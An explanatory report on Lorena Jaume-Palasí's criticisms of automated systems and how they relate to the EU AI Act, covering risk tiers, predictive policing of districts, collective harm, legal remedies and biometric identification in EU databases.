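# Lorena Jaume-Palasí on the EU AI Act

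## Who is Lorena Jaume-Palasí, and what does the AI Act do?

Lorena Jaume-Palasí is a Spanish researcher in ethics and legal philosophy who writes and advises on automation and its effects on society. She co-founded AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that examines automated decision-making, and later founded The Ethical Tech Society. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the first draft on 21 April 2021, and the law has been in force since August 2024. It takes a risk-based approach, with stricter duties for more dangerous uses of AI.

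Jaume-Palasí has spoken against biometric identification, which the Act restricts. This is the practice of finding out who someone is by comparing their face or other body data with many stored records. She has also argued that a legal system built on individual rights has trouble regulating the common good, an argument that matters for any law about systems that sort whole populations.

### Career and advisory roles

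AlgorithmWatch began as an initiative of four people, whom its website names as Jaume-Palasí, the journalist Lorenz Matzat, Matthias Spielkamp and Katharina Anna Zweig. Jaume-Palasí was executive director when RightsCon, a conference on digital rights, published its speaker profile *Lorena Jaume-Palasi*; AlgorithmWatch's website gives that title to Spielkamp. AlgorithmWatch campaigned over the AI Act after she had left, so its positions on the law are not evidence of hers.

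By 2019 she was running The Ethical Tech Society. Her profile for that year's re:publica, a conference on digital society, describes it as a non-profit that researches automation and digitisation and assesses their relevance for society. The profile also mentions her role as head of the secretariat of the German section of the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations discussion body. The OSCE, a security organisation of European, Central Asian and North American states, lists her as chair of an expert group on hate speech within a project on AI and freedom of expression.

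Biographies disagree about which Spanish government body she was appointed to, and when. NEXT Conference's *Lorena Jaume-Palasí* says the government appointed her in 2017 to a "High-Level Expert Council on Artificial Intelligence and Big Data". Revista IDEES's *Lorena Jaume-Palasí*, from a Catalan journal, gives the same year but calls the body a "Wise Committee". These look like two translations of one Spanish name. Burg Hülshoff's *Lorena Jaume-Palasí*, published by a German cultural centre, instead names a National Council for Artificial Intelligence and gives the year as 2020. This is more likely a second appointment than a mistake, since a Spanish yearbook of 2021 still described her as an adviser to the government.

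Three biographies also put her on an EU expert group on AI. *Lorena Jaume-Palasi*, from the German AI research network Cyber Valley, lists her as a member, while NEXT Conference and Ars Electronica's *Key Note* (2020) list her as a former member. The latter two refer to the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which the Commission set up in 2018 and whose ethics guidelines informed the 2021 proposal. If the biographies are right, she took some part in preparing the law but had left the group by September 2020, before there was a draft to comment on. Speakers usually supply such biographies themselves, so the agreement between these three may only reflect a shared source.

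Burg Hülshoff describes Jaume-Palasí as an adviser to the European Parliament. According to her 2019 re:publica profile, she had testified several times before the Parliament and the European Commission on AI and ethics. That testimony came more than a year before the Commission proposed the AI Act.

### What she has said in public

There is no known public remark in which Jaume-Palasí names the AI Act. This is more certain for English and German sources than for Spanish and Catalan ones, and radio programmes or recordings of parliamentary hearings could still contain such a remark.

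The available record is small and scattered. It includes slides from 2017 and an essay on automation and society. On 10 September 2020, seven months before the Commission published its draft, she gave a keynote in English at Ars Electronica, an Austrian festival of art and technology. A Spanish interview appeared in 2021. In February 2023, while the Parliament was still working on its amendments, she gave a long interview on biometrics and never named the law.

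Of these, the 2021 interview comes closest to a verdict on EU legislation. *Conversación con Lorena Jaume Palasí* appeared in the yearbook of CIDOB, a research centre for international affairs in Barcelona, as an edited version of a longer filmed conversation. The interviewer, Carme Colomina, asked what Jaume-Palasí thought of the EU's proposals for regulating online platforms: the fight against disinformation, the update of the e-commerce directive, and the new proposal on digital services, which the Commission had presented in December 2020. The question did not mention AI, and the conversation may have taken place before April 2021.

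Jaume-Palasí answered that two ideas of law were about to collide. One comes from Silicon Valley, where people believe technology can solve every social problem. She thought it very unrealistic to expect that regulating technological processes would also regulate the social conflicts they produce. The other is the Romano-Germanic legal tradition, the most widespread in Europe, in which lawmakers must decide in advance which value a law is to protect. She also expected collisions between different rights and between different rights holders. She added that Europe was concentrating on data processing, with rules for governing algorithms and for hardware and firmware (the software built into a device). She described this as a more "horizontal" regulation, which cuts across sectors and is meant to lead to laws for each field.

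Her answer shows, at most, a general scepticism about how much technology law can achieve. The AI Act is a horizontal law that regulates the governance of algorithms, and its main duties fall on the makers of AI systems, so her doubt about regulating technological processes could be read as an objection to it. But she did not draw that conclusion, and she described a habit of European legal culture without rejecting it.

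Elsewhere in the interview, she is more critical of lawmaking itself. She told CIDOB that three ambitions have shaped European law: to define the essence of the human being and derive rules from it, to legislate from a neutral standpoint, and to write rules that hold universally. She considers all three a problem in both legislation and algorithm design, because large universal categories cannot capture a person's ambiguity and complexity, and no legislator can be independent of their own circumstances.

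She is not against regulation, though. She compared digitisation with the arrival of cars in cities a hundred years ago, when there were no traffic rules and people and the law had to adapt to each other. She objects that governments regulate the large technology companies as members of one sector when they have become social infrastructure. She argued that a state that criticises these companies for lacking ethics cannot also ask them to act as judges of the new social reality.

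### The four levels of risk

The AI Act starts from how someone uses an AI system, so it is built quite differently from a law on infrastructure. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* describes the Act's four risk tiers, which were already in the 2021 proposal.

| Level | What the law does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Bans the practice | Scoring people on their social behaviour and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting |
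| High risk | Requires checks before and after the system is sold or used | Software that ranks job applicants |
| Limited risk | Requires openness towards the people affected | A chatbot, whose users must learn that they are dealing with a machine |
| Minimal risk | Adds no new duties of this kind | A spam filter |

The 2021 proposal banned social scoring only by or on behalf of public authorities, but the ban was extended to private companies during the negotiations. Some bans also have exceptions. Plattform Lernende Systeme's *AI Act der Europäischen Union* (2024), a German summary, uses real-time biometric surveillance in public spaces as its example of a prohibited practice, but the law makes exceptions for the police.

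Most of the Act's detail concerns high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside check under EU law, such as a medical device or a lift. It is also high-risk if it serves one of the uses that the law lists under eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare, policing, migration and border control, and the courts and democratic processes. The final law added an exception that lets a provider treat a listed system as not high-risk if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that judgement. The exception does not apply to systems that profile people.

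The provider is the company or public body that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The European Commission's 2021 proposal, *Vorschlag für eine Verordnung des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates zur Festlegung*, already placed most of the work on the provider, and the final law kept that arrangement. The provider of the recruitment software, for example, must identify and reduce its risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The training data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the provider must examine them for bias. The system must keep logs, come with instructions that an employer can follow, and allow a human to oversee it and override its output. The provider must also ensure suitable accuracy and protection against attack. After the sale, it must monitor how the software performs and report serious incidents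 to the authorities.

Before the system goes on the market, the provider must show that it has done all this by completing a conformity assessment, a procedure borrowed from product safety law. For most of the listed uses, including recruitment, providers carry out the assessment themselves and don't need approval from an outside body. They compare their own quality management and technical documentation with the law's requirements, sign a declaration, attach the CE mark also found on toys and electrical goods, and enter the system in an EU database. Providers of biometric systems need an independent assessor if they have not fully applied the official technical standards. AI inside regulated products goes through the existing checks for those products, which often involve an outside body.

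Public authorities can demand the documents later and order a faulty system off the market. So in most cases, no independent body examines a high-risk system until people have begun to use it.

Organisations that use a high-risk system, which the law calls deployers, also have duties, although lighter ones. An employer must follow the instructions and assign competent staff to oversee the software. Public bodies and some private firms must also assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it, a duty the 2021 proposal did not include.

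### From proposal to amendment

The law took a little over three years to pass. The European Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, according to Taylor Wessing's *Konsolidierte Fassung der KI-Verordnung (EP-Vorschlag)* (2023), a law firm's compilation of the amendments. ChatGPT had appeared after the Commission wrote its draft, and the Parliament wanted duties for the large models behind such services, which the draft had not foreseen. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2024), is dated 13 June 2024.

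The AI Act took effect in stages. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, the law entered into force on 1 August 2024, but the bans began on 2 February 2025, along with a duty on companies to make sure that staff who work with AI understand it. Rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, followed on 2 August 2025, as did those on national authorities and penalties. Most of the remaining provisions, including the duties for high-risk uses, were due on 2 August 2026, which DLA Piper now calls the "original" date.

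The reason is a set of amendments known as the digital omnibus. The European Commission's *Vorschlag für eine Verordnung des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates zur Änderung* (2025), which went to the Council on 20 November 2025, aimed to simplify how the Act takes effect. The Commission wanted to delay the high-risk duties until technical standards and other aids were ready, or until 2 December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, in which national governments sit, adopted the amendments as the *Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung zur KI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026.

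In December 2026, the bans and the rules for general-purpose models apply, but under the timetable the Commission proposed, the high-risk duties do not yet. The maker of the recruitment software would have another year to complete a conformity assessment, and nobody could yet judge from experience how well the high-risk duties, the central part of the law, work.

### The GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older law, already covers much of what AI systems do with information about people. It has applied since May 2018 to personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person. An organisation needs a legal ground to use such data, such as consent, a contract or a legal obligation, and may collect only what it needs for a stated purpose. People can ask to see their data, have errors corrected, have the data deleted in some cases, and object to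 certain uses. With some exceptions, they also have a right not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect them, such as the automatic refusal of a loan. Anyone who thinks an organisation has broken these rules can complain to a data protection authority or go to court. The GDPR continues to apply alongside the AI Act, so the recruitment software may fall under both. *The Pitfalls of the European Union’s Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, contrasts the GDPR's "rights-based" approach with the Act's reliance on levels of risk, and argues that the change weakens the protection of human rights. This is the article's criticism, not Jaume-Palasí's, and she also has doubts about individual rights.

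## Can risk classes and individual rights deal with harm to groups?

Jaume-Palasí doubts that individual rights are enough because she thinks AI systems barely deal with individuals. In *Societies in the automation era*, an essay from 2019 or later, she and Peralta argue that these systems sort people into groups and that "the identity of individuals is no longer relevant." An online shop that seems to know its customer has placed her in many categories at once, a combination she shares with many other people. She may never learn which group she is in, and the group may not have a familiar name, such as women or pensioners.

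They argue that law has the opposite problem because it focuses on individuals. Western constitutions justify state power by the protection it gives to each citizen's rights, so democracies "do not understand collectives". Most legal tools for assessing and repairing harm are designed around an injured individual, and labour law is one of the few exceptions. Yet they say "there is such a thing as societal harm", and that people can be harmed even when no one's fundamental rights have been infringed.

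Collective harm is harm to a group or to society that may not show up as a provable injury to any one person. Structural harm comes from how institutions and power are arranged, rather than from a fault in one system. The essay's example of collective harm is a map of users' running and cycling routes published by Strava, a fitness app. The data were anonymous, but almost the only users in Afghanistan's Helmand province were foreign soldiers, so the map showed where their bases were.

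In *Beyond the individual*, Smuha (2021) saw a similar gap in the legal reviews of AI then under way, including the Commission's, because they dealt mainly with individuals and less with groups. Smuha also distinguishes harm to a group from harm to society as a whole, such as damage to the democratic process. The essay does not make this distinction clearly.

The essay argues from examples and the history of ideas, and it names neither the AI Act nor the GDPR. It also overstates its case. When a bank's software refuses a loan, the refusal affects one person, who knows about it and can contest it. The argument is much stronger where a system changes conditions for many people without deciding anything about any of them, as with police patrols.

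### The four districts

Police in several parts of Germany have used software that predicts burglaries. According to Jaume-Palasí and Peralta, it uses anonymous data on the type of crime, the burglars' method and the location. The data protection authorities allowed it because it processed no personal data and so lay outside their jurisdiction. Jaume-Palasí and Peralta grant that the software makes sense in regions with few officers, where it can help police plan better patrols. But old records may over-represent some districts, and the software could amplify that bias. If more police appear in poorer areas, residents may feel safer, or those who can afford to leave may do so.

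She had raised the subject earlier, before a specialist audience. Jaume-Palasí (2017), in *Technikneutrale Ethik*, a talk at the summer academy of Schleswig-Holstein's data protection authority, took as its subtitle "why data protection falls so short". In her slides, Jaume-Palasí set out these figures:

| District | Germans | Offenders | Share | Foreign residents | Offenders | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
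| A | 500 | 15 | 3.00% | 700 | 10 | 1.43% |
| B | 1,000 | 10 | 1.00% | 150 | 1 | 0.67% |
| C | 1,500 | 4 | 0.27% | 100 | 0 | 0.00% |
| D | 7,000 | 1 | 0.01% | 50 | 0 | 0.00% |
| All | 10,000 | 30 | 0.30% | 1,000 | 11 | 1.10% |

Foreign residents offend less often than Germans in every district, but more than three times as often over the whole town. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every subgroup reverses when the subgroups are combined. It happens here because 70% of the foreign residents live in district A, where offending is common in both groups, compared with 5% of the Germans. Most Germans live in district D, where hardly anyone offends. If the foreign residents were spread across the districts as the Germans are, and their rate in each district stayed the same, about 0.14% of them would offend, less than half the German figure.

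The slides contain only the table and a few headings, among them "Predictive policing" and "Diskriminierung des Raums" (discrimination of space), so a reader has to infer how she connected them. The following example is one possible reading. Suppose the police delete every name and nationality and keep only the number of offenders in each district, so that they use no personal data to choose where to patrol. District A has 25 of the town's 41 offenders but only 11% of its people, so police who use software to rank districts will send patrols there. Those patrols reach 70% of the foreign residents and 5% of the Germans, although the Germans in district A offend at twice the rate of their foreign neighbours. They also reach 1,175 people who have done nothing. Officers who spend more time in district A will record more offences there, and if those records go back into the software, the district's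 ranking can rise even if nobody's behaviour has changed.

The round numbers in the example look invented. The table also counts offenders by where they live, whereas burglary software needs data on where burglaries happen, and the two match only if people offend close to home. District A also has the most offenders per head, so patrols there might protect its residents.

The Markup (2021), in a history of predictive policing in the United States, recounts that extra policing of crime "hot spots" in the 1990s reduced crime without necessarily moving it elsewhere. But critics, including a federal judge, called some of the tactics, such as stop-and-frisk, civil rights abuses. European police forces are also developing and using location-focused systems. Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties, argues that predictions from historical police data lead to over-policing of migrants and people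 from low-income areas. Whether patrols help or harm a district depends largely on what officers do there, and a data protection authority that checks only for personal data will not find that out.

### Does the Act's ban reach predictions about places?

The AI Act's ban on crime prediction does not cover ranking districts by crime risk. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* sets out three conditions for the ban: someone must sell or use an AI system for the prohibited purpose, the system must assess the risk that a person will commit a crime, and the assessment must rest solely on profiling or on the person's traits and characteristics. *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, confirms that a ban applies only if all its conditions are met.

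The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, put place-based crime prediction outside the ban. The law firm Freshfields notes that the ban can still apply if the police use location data to profile a person. The Act's preamble lists place of residence among the characteristics that must not be the sole basis for predicting a crime. So the police may not rate a man as a likely burglar just because he lives in district A, but the ban does not stop them from rating the district's burglary risk and patrolling his street.

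The reasons for the ban explain this gap. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the ban exists because people should be judged on what they have done and the law presumes them innocent. These reasons don't apply to ranking districts, which involves no accusation against an individual. The ban covers software that profiles several people at once, but only if the software assesses people rather than places. The guidelines acknowledge that predictions from historical crime data can reinforce bias and erode trust in the police. This is close to the essay's concern, but the guidelines treat it as a problem with predicting what people will do.

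The Future of Privacy Forum also says that systems that escape the ban will count as high-risk. That holds for systems that assess people. The Act's high-risk police uses include software that estimates someone's risk of offending or becoming a victim, and software that profiles people in an investigation. One entry mentions the past criminal behaviour of "groups", which a lawyer might try to stretch to cover the residents of a district. If that argument fails, software that only ranks districts is not high-risk, and its provider has no duty under the Act to examine the data for bias.

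The Act does consider groups, since its ban on social scoring covers groups of persons as well as individuals. The European Commission explains that treatment can be "unfavourable" without causing any particular damage, such as when a score leads to some people being singled out for extra inspections. The ban can also cover unfair treatment that anti-discrimination law misses, because that law protects only certain groups. One prohibited example is a tax authority that sorts benefit claimants by criteria such as low income and dual nationality and drives many families into debt.

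This partly answers the criticism that the law covers only individual damage, but it would probably not help district A. The people in the group must themselves receive a score for their behaviour or characteristics. The guidelines in principle exclude scores for legal entities that affect people only indirectly, as when a municipality's score decides its budget. A ranking of districts looks more like a score of this kind.

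The Commission could close the gap without a new law. It can add uses to the high-risk list under existing headings, such as policing. When it does so, the final Act requires it to consider whether a system could disproportionately affect a particular group.

### Individual rights and provider duties

Jaume-Palasí is not known to have compared the GDPR with the AI Act. Her most direct criticism of data protection law predates both. McNulty (2014), in *Ethics, Privacy and Discrimination in the Age of Big Data*, recorded a talk in which she said that the early regulators had a few powerful states and corporations in mind. She said they classified data by sensitivity and never settled which values they wanted to protect, such as privacy, free speech or freedom from discrimination. She saw no need for new ethical principles at the time, because in her view justice does not depend on the amount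 of data. In the later essay she keeps the old principles but calls for new legal criteria, so her position had shifted, at least in emphasis.

The GDPR gives people rights only when an organisation is using their personal data. Police work falls under a separate EU directive on data protection in law enforcement, which has the same condition. By contrast, the AI Act regulates systems according to their purpose, so a provider can have duties even if its system uses no personal data and nobody has complained.

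The Act's method is therefore more promising for district A, even though its present list seems to leave the district out. *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* favours the GDPR's approach, but it assesses how well a law protects human rights, whereas Jaume-Palasí asks about harm that remains when those rights are intact. For example, a resident of district A could have every right in the GDPR and still have no file to ask for.

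Speaking to Samila (2024) in *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of the Act, defended checks in advance. He said the United States lets innovation proceed and relies on citizens and companies to go to court afterwards, while Europeans prefer to prevent harm when risks are just emerging. He accepted that this can constrain innovation and was not sure the Act had found the right balance for small companies. Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, also considers risk-based regulation the right approach.

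Mazzini said little about groups, but his argument is fairly strong in their case. A lawsuit needs a claimant who knows of an injury and can prove it. Collective harm may produce no such person, but a duty to test beforehand doesn't depend on one. Jaume-Palasí's essay also calls for assessment of a system's impact, so she and Mazzini may disagree less about when to assess a system than about what to look for. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and its high-risk class concerns health, safety and fundamental rights. Severity is hard to judge when a neighbourhood slowly loses the residents who can afford to move.

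*The European Union's AI Act*, a critical book chapter, makes the more practical objection that the Act gives providers key regulatory tasks without adequate oversight or effective redress. This matters especially for groups, because a company that sells the same software to twenty towns may test it carefully and still not know that most of one town's foreign residents live in a single district. The police force that uses the software there is more likely to know, but the Act gives users lighter duties.

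In the most thorough reply to Jaume-Palasí, *From Privacy to Infrastructure Regulation*, Yang and Yan (2026) argue that critics confuse data protection with privacy. Privacy shields a person from intrusion, but European data protection began in the 1970s as a response to governments' computerised population registers and was meant to govern whole systems. Their example is the German Constitutional Court's 1983 ruling on a planned census. The court demanded safeguards, such as limits on what the data could be used for and independent supervision, but did not forbid the census, which went ahead in 1987.

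They find the same concern in the GDPR. It requires organisations to carry out impact assessments and keep records, and those that monitor people on a large scale must appoint a data protection officer. The GDPR's preamble lists discrimination as a possible result of misusing data, which partly answers the complaint Jaume-Palasí made in 2014. Yang and Yan list three kinds of collective harm that data protection should address: growing imbalances of power, the sorting of populations into groups that are treated differently, and the steering of people's behaviour.

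One of Yang and Yan's examples is very close to Jaume-Palasí's. British police used crime maps that sorted neighbourhoods by crime level, which can over time affect insurance premiums, property values and access to services. But the example also exposes the weak point in their reply, because a map of burglaries per neighbourhood may contain no personal data, and then none of the GDPR's safeguards apply to it, even those with a collective purpose. Yang and Yan show that data protection law is less individualistic than the essay suggests, but not that it covers the German burglary software. They also share some of her criticism, since they want regulators to rely less on consent and individual control and more on the accountability of institutions.

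### Who can notice and complain?

Discovering that patrols mostly affect foreign residents requires the patrol records and the residence figures for the whole town. A resident who sees a police car every evening has neither, but a newspaper or a campaign group might obtain them. It therefore matters whether the law lets people complain when they have not been harmed themselves.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *People, risk and the unique requirements of AI* (2022) pointed out that the 2021 proposal contained no individual right to complain or to receive information, and no right to collective action. The institute, a research body based in London, blamed the product safety model, which recognised only the provider of a system and the organisation using it. It wanted the law to include "affected persons", even those whose data the system does not use, which would have covered the residents of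 district A. It also asked for regular evaluations after a system goes into use, because software that passes a bias test in the laboratory can still discriminate in practice.

Lawmakers adopted part of this. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier (2026), in *Europe Is Looking To Water Down AI Protections. It Should Reinforce Them*, explain that any person or organisation, affected or not, can now complain to an authority. This suits collective harm, because a campaign group can present statistics without first finding a victim. But the authority has no duty to reply or investigate, and the Act does not provide for a court to review how it handles the complaint. The complaint must also concern a breach of the Act, and a police force that ranks districts may not be breaching it.

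The Act's right to an explanation is narrower. People can use it only if someone has made a decision about them with the help of certain high-risk systems and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. A rejected applicant for benefits could use it, but someone who lives on a heavily patrolled street could not, because they have received no decision to ask about.

Fundamental rights impact assessments come closer to what Jaume-Palasí wants. The 2024 text requires a public body that is about to use a high-risk system to describe which groups the system is likely to affect, what harm they might suffer and what will happen if that harm occurs. The body must then notify the supervisory authority of the results. A police force that did this honestly for district A might well notice which groups live there. But the duty doesn't cover software outside the high-risk class. And because the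 body assesses its own use of the system, the value of the assessment depends largely on whether it is willing to ask awkward questions.

Organisations can also go to court on behalf of others in some cases. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier confirm that the EU's Representative Actions Directive covers breaches of the AI Act. They warn, however, that such cases are expensive and hard to fund, and that nobody yet knows how useful they will be. Because the directive protects consumers against traders, it could help an insurer's customers but would hardly help residents in a dispute with the police.

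The GDPR also lets a person ask a non-profit organisation to complain or sue for them, and member states may let such organisations act without being asked. In a case that a German consumer federation brought against Meta, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that an organisation acting without being asked need only identify the category of people affected, not name an individual victim. This remedy is more collective than the essay's picture of European law suggests, but it still requires that someone has processed personal data.

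Discrimination law remains a fallback. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier explain that once a claimant establishes a preliminary case, the burden of proof shifts to the other side, which helps when only that side understands the software. But the claimant bears the cost and risk of the lawsuit, and Lazaro Cabrera and Maier think a focus on individual redress fails to address structural inequality. When they wrote in March 2026, lawmakers were still negotiating the digital omnibus, and none of the proposals under discussion strengthened people's means of redress.

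Jaume-Palasí and Peralta would assess possible harm before anyone has a complaint. They suggest borrowing criteria from European spatial planning, in which authorities ask how a new road or power line will affect social cohesion, diversity and fair access to public services. A town could ask the same questions about the software's effects on district A before buying it, whether or not the software used personal data.

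## Why does she reject biometric identification, and what does the Act allow?

In her February 2023 interview with Oxfam, Jaume-Palasí saw no positive use for biometrics, which means recognising people from body data such as faces, fingerprints and irises. This goes much further than her position on burglary software, for which she asks for better assessment. The interview does not name the AI Act, so it isn't a judgement on the Act's biometric rules.

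She argues that modern biometrics inherits nineteenth-century methods of controlling people. In her view, it works with statistical categories, which strip away the context needed to recognise a person, and collecting more data on a group does not bring that group fairer treatment. She also argues that the infrastructure outlasts its first purpose and that new systems are tried first on vulnerable people. She worries more about states than companies, and says EU rules themselves promote biometrics in payments, digital identity and border databases.

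Biometrics covers both identification and verification. In verification, software compares a person's data only with the record of the identity that the person claims. AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, calls this authentication. *Remote biometric identification*, a guide from the digital rights network EDRi, gives unlocking a phone with your face as an example of a use that EU law generally accepts, and surveillance of people walking through a public space as an example of one that it doesn't. Jaume-Palasí objects to biometrics in payments as well as at borders, so her rejection covers both verification and identification.

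### Colonial Bengal and the refugee camps

William Herschel, a British administrator in Bengal, began experimenting with fingerprints in 1858, according to *Three Pillars of Identity Intelligence* (2026), an article in a CIA journal. AlgorithmWatch's *Remote biometric identification is a colonial boomerang* explains that he could not tell Indians apart and did not trust the traditional institutions for establishing identity. It dates the first attempt to identify an entire population to India in the 1860s. Police in London and Paris later collected fingerprints and mug shots only from criminals and suspects.

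In Paris, Alphonse Bertillon measured prisoners' bodies so that the police could recognise repeat offenders. Francis Galton, the founder of eugenics, promoted fingerprinting in Britain. *The Birth of Biometric Security* argues that both men foresaw systems that would control populations by verifying each person's identity.

Her history is sound, but the origin of a method doesn't determine whether using it today is wrong. Galton also developed the idea of statistical correlation, which researchers now use to detect discrimination. The history matters more if authorities still impose identification on people who can't refuse.

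Graf (2018), introducing an interview with the author Ariana Dongus, describes refugee camps run by the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, where people who refused an iris scan lost their claim to aid. Graf presents these camps as test sites for technology that companies later sell in the West. Forced Migration Review reports that UNHCR promised in 2016 to use biometric registration in 75 operations by 2020, and that the number had reached 90 by 2023. Refugees have few ways to challenge the system or get redress when it fails.

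Biometric technology doesn't always reach vulnerable people first, since buyers of expensive phones got face unlocking early on. But they can choose a PIN instead. Jaume-Palasí also distrusts leaving such choices to users. She told CIDOB in 2021 that procedures that do so, such as privacy consents, are unethical because users can't be expected to understand what they are accepting. That is a good reason to doubt consent forms, but it only weakly supports objecting to people using face unlocking on their own phones.

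Her claim that biometrics has no positive use is the hardest to defend. *EU Agency for Fundamental Rights reports on risks of biometric IT systems*, an article on the trade news site Biometric Update, summarises a 2018 report in which the EU's rights agency found that biometric systems can help to combat identity theft and trace missing migrant children. The agency also warned of unfair treatment in asylum procedures. Oxfam itself is more moderate than Jaume-Palasí. It suspended its use of biometrics in 2015, but Biometric Update's *Oxfam approves policy to use biometrics in humanitarian programs* describes a later policy that permits biometrics within "red lines".

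### Would perfect accuracy answer her objections?

Face recognition software turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers and measures how similar that list is to others on file. The operator sets a threshold for what counts as a match. With a lower threshold, the software finds more of the people being sought but also flags more people by mistake.

Jaume-Palasí's complaint about lost context applies better to software that guesses someone's ethnicity or mood from their face than to face matching, which looks for one particular person. Still, a match shows only that two faces are alike, so an officer needs other information to know whether an arrest warrant is still valid or what the person is doing there.

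The best facial recognition systems now make very few mistakes on good photographs. The Japanese company NEC reported an error rate of 0.07% in a 2025 test by the US standards agency NIST, in which software searched for faces among 12 million people. Police software can be much less accurate. In December 2025 the British government published the National Physical Laboratory's tests of the program that police forces used to search their national database of custody photographs. At one setting, when the person was not in the database, the program still returned a match for 0.04% of white people, 4.0% of Asian people and 5.5% of black people. The rate for black women was 9.9%.

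Live systems can have very low error rates because most passers-by trigger no alert. London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and reported ten false alerts. Eight of the ten people were black, which is concerning, though ten cases are too few to measure bias precisely.

More data can narrow such gaps. When NIST compared algorithms in 2019, many of them wrongly matched Asian and African faces ten to a hundred times as often as white ones, but some algorithms developed in China did not have this problem with East Asian faces, most likely because their developers had trained them on more of those faces. So Jaume-Palasí would be wrong if she meant that more data never reduces errors for a group.

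Her claim, however, is about fair treatment, which fewer errors don't guarantee. In *Biometric aesthetics*, Heynen (2020) examined IBM's Diversity in Faces project, which tried to address inequities in face recognition, and argued that such projects cannot overcome basic contradictions in the science. Heynen wanted to challenge biometrics as a whole, not reform it. Even if Heynen is wrong, there is a practical difficulty, because the police can more easily find people from a group that the software recognises more reliably.

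Suppose 100,000 people walk through a station each day, the police are looking for 500 of them, and facial recognition software flags those 500 without ever making a mistake. The software still examines everyone's face, and the police still decide whom to put on the watchlist. If they have watched one district more closely than others for years, its residents may be over-represented on the watchlist and therefore among the people flagged.

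*Policing FRT*, published by the civil liberties network INCLO, goes further and argues that perfect accuracy would multiply the risks to people's rights, because they could no longer be anonymous in public. Most of Jaume-Palasí's case would still hold too. Perfect accuracy would end mistaken arrests and unequal error rates, but it would make a tracking network more useful to a government that wanted to abuse it. It would also strengthen the case for police use, because the network would be more useful for finding a kidnapped child.

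### Whose data do the EU's databases hold?

The EU's databases are good evidence that infrastructure outlasts its first purpose. Eurodac, a fingerprint database of asylum seekers, opened in 2003 to help governments work out which country should handle an asylum claim. Since 2015, police forces have also been able to search it when investigating serious crimes. Jaume-Palasí made this point about digital infrastructure to CIDOB during the pandemic, comparing it to a motorway that remains after the emergency that prompted it. She added that inequalities grow in a crisis, and that systems built during one carry those greater inequalities.

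Her example at the border is the Common Identity Repository (CIR), an EU database that joins identity and biometric records from several border, visa and justice systems. Sources disagree about its size. Statewatch's *Building the biometric state* counts five databases, while Biometric Update's *EU border agency says biometrics interoperability framework includes robust safeguards* counts six and adds that the data will cover European citizens as well. Statewatch's count matches the 2019 regulations that created the CIR. They list these sources:

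| System | Whose records it supplies |
|---|---|
| Entry/Exit System | Non-EU travellers on short stays |
| Visa Information System | Visa applicants |
| ETIAS | Travellers who need no visa but must apply for permission to travel |
| Eurodac | Asylum seekers and some irregular migrants |
| ECRIS-TCN | Non-EU citizens with criminal convictions in the EU |

The sixth system is probably the Schengen Information System, which holds police and border alerts. It can include EU citizens and is part of the same search network, but its records stay outside the CIR. ETIAS supplies names and travel document details but no biometrics. Almost all the data in the CIR is therefore about people who are not EU citizens. The main exception is convicted people who hold both an EU and a non-EU nationality.

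Most people in the CIR cannot vote in the countries that run it, which supports Jaume-Palasí's point about vulnerable people. It would be wrong to call the CIR a biometric register of Europeans. Biometric Update's *Increased interoperability of EU biometric databases may be impacting human rights* reports the criticism that such systems treat non-EU nationals as risk categories rather than as individuals.

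The police can use the CIR in two ways. EAB (2019), a conference report from the European Association for Biometrics, explains that an officer can take a person's biometric data and search the repository to identify them. National law must first permit such checks. In criminal investigations, officers first learn whether one of the databases has a record of the person and then request access to it. Statewatch found that national authorities had made little progress in acquiring the equipment for identity checks, and saw a chance to insist on proper equality and data protection assessments before they acquired it.

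eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs these databases, gives the case in favour. It argues that biometrics balances speed, convenience, accuracy and security, and that users and society accept it. The argument works well for a traveller who wants a short queue at passport control. It says little about an asylum seeker, whose acceptance nobody needs.

Jaume-Palasí's claim that EU rules promote biometrics elsewhere is partly right. The European University Institute's *Biometric data regulation* includes the EU's payment and digital identity laws among those that deal with biometric data. But the payment rules require customers to provide two of three kinds of proof: something they know, something they have and something they are. A bank card and a PIN are enough. According to AVPA, a trade association for age verification companies, the EU's new digital identity wallet also accepts a PIN, which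 AVPA considers a weakness. These laws make biometrics easier to adopt but don't require them. EU law does require them for national identity cards, whose chips must contain a facial image and two fingerprints.

### From Parliament's ban to the final exceptions

The AI Act's rules on identification changed considerably during the negotiations, and Parliament came closest to Jaume-Palasí's position.

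| Text | Live identification in public places | Later identification from recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 proposal | Bans police use, with exceptions | Allows it as a high-risk use |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Bans all use, without exceptions | Bans it unless a court authorises a search over a serious crime already committed |
| 2024 law | Bans police use, with narrower exceptions | Allows it as a high-risk use, in most cases with authorisation |

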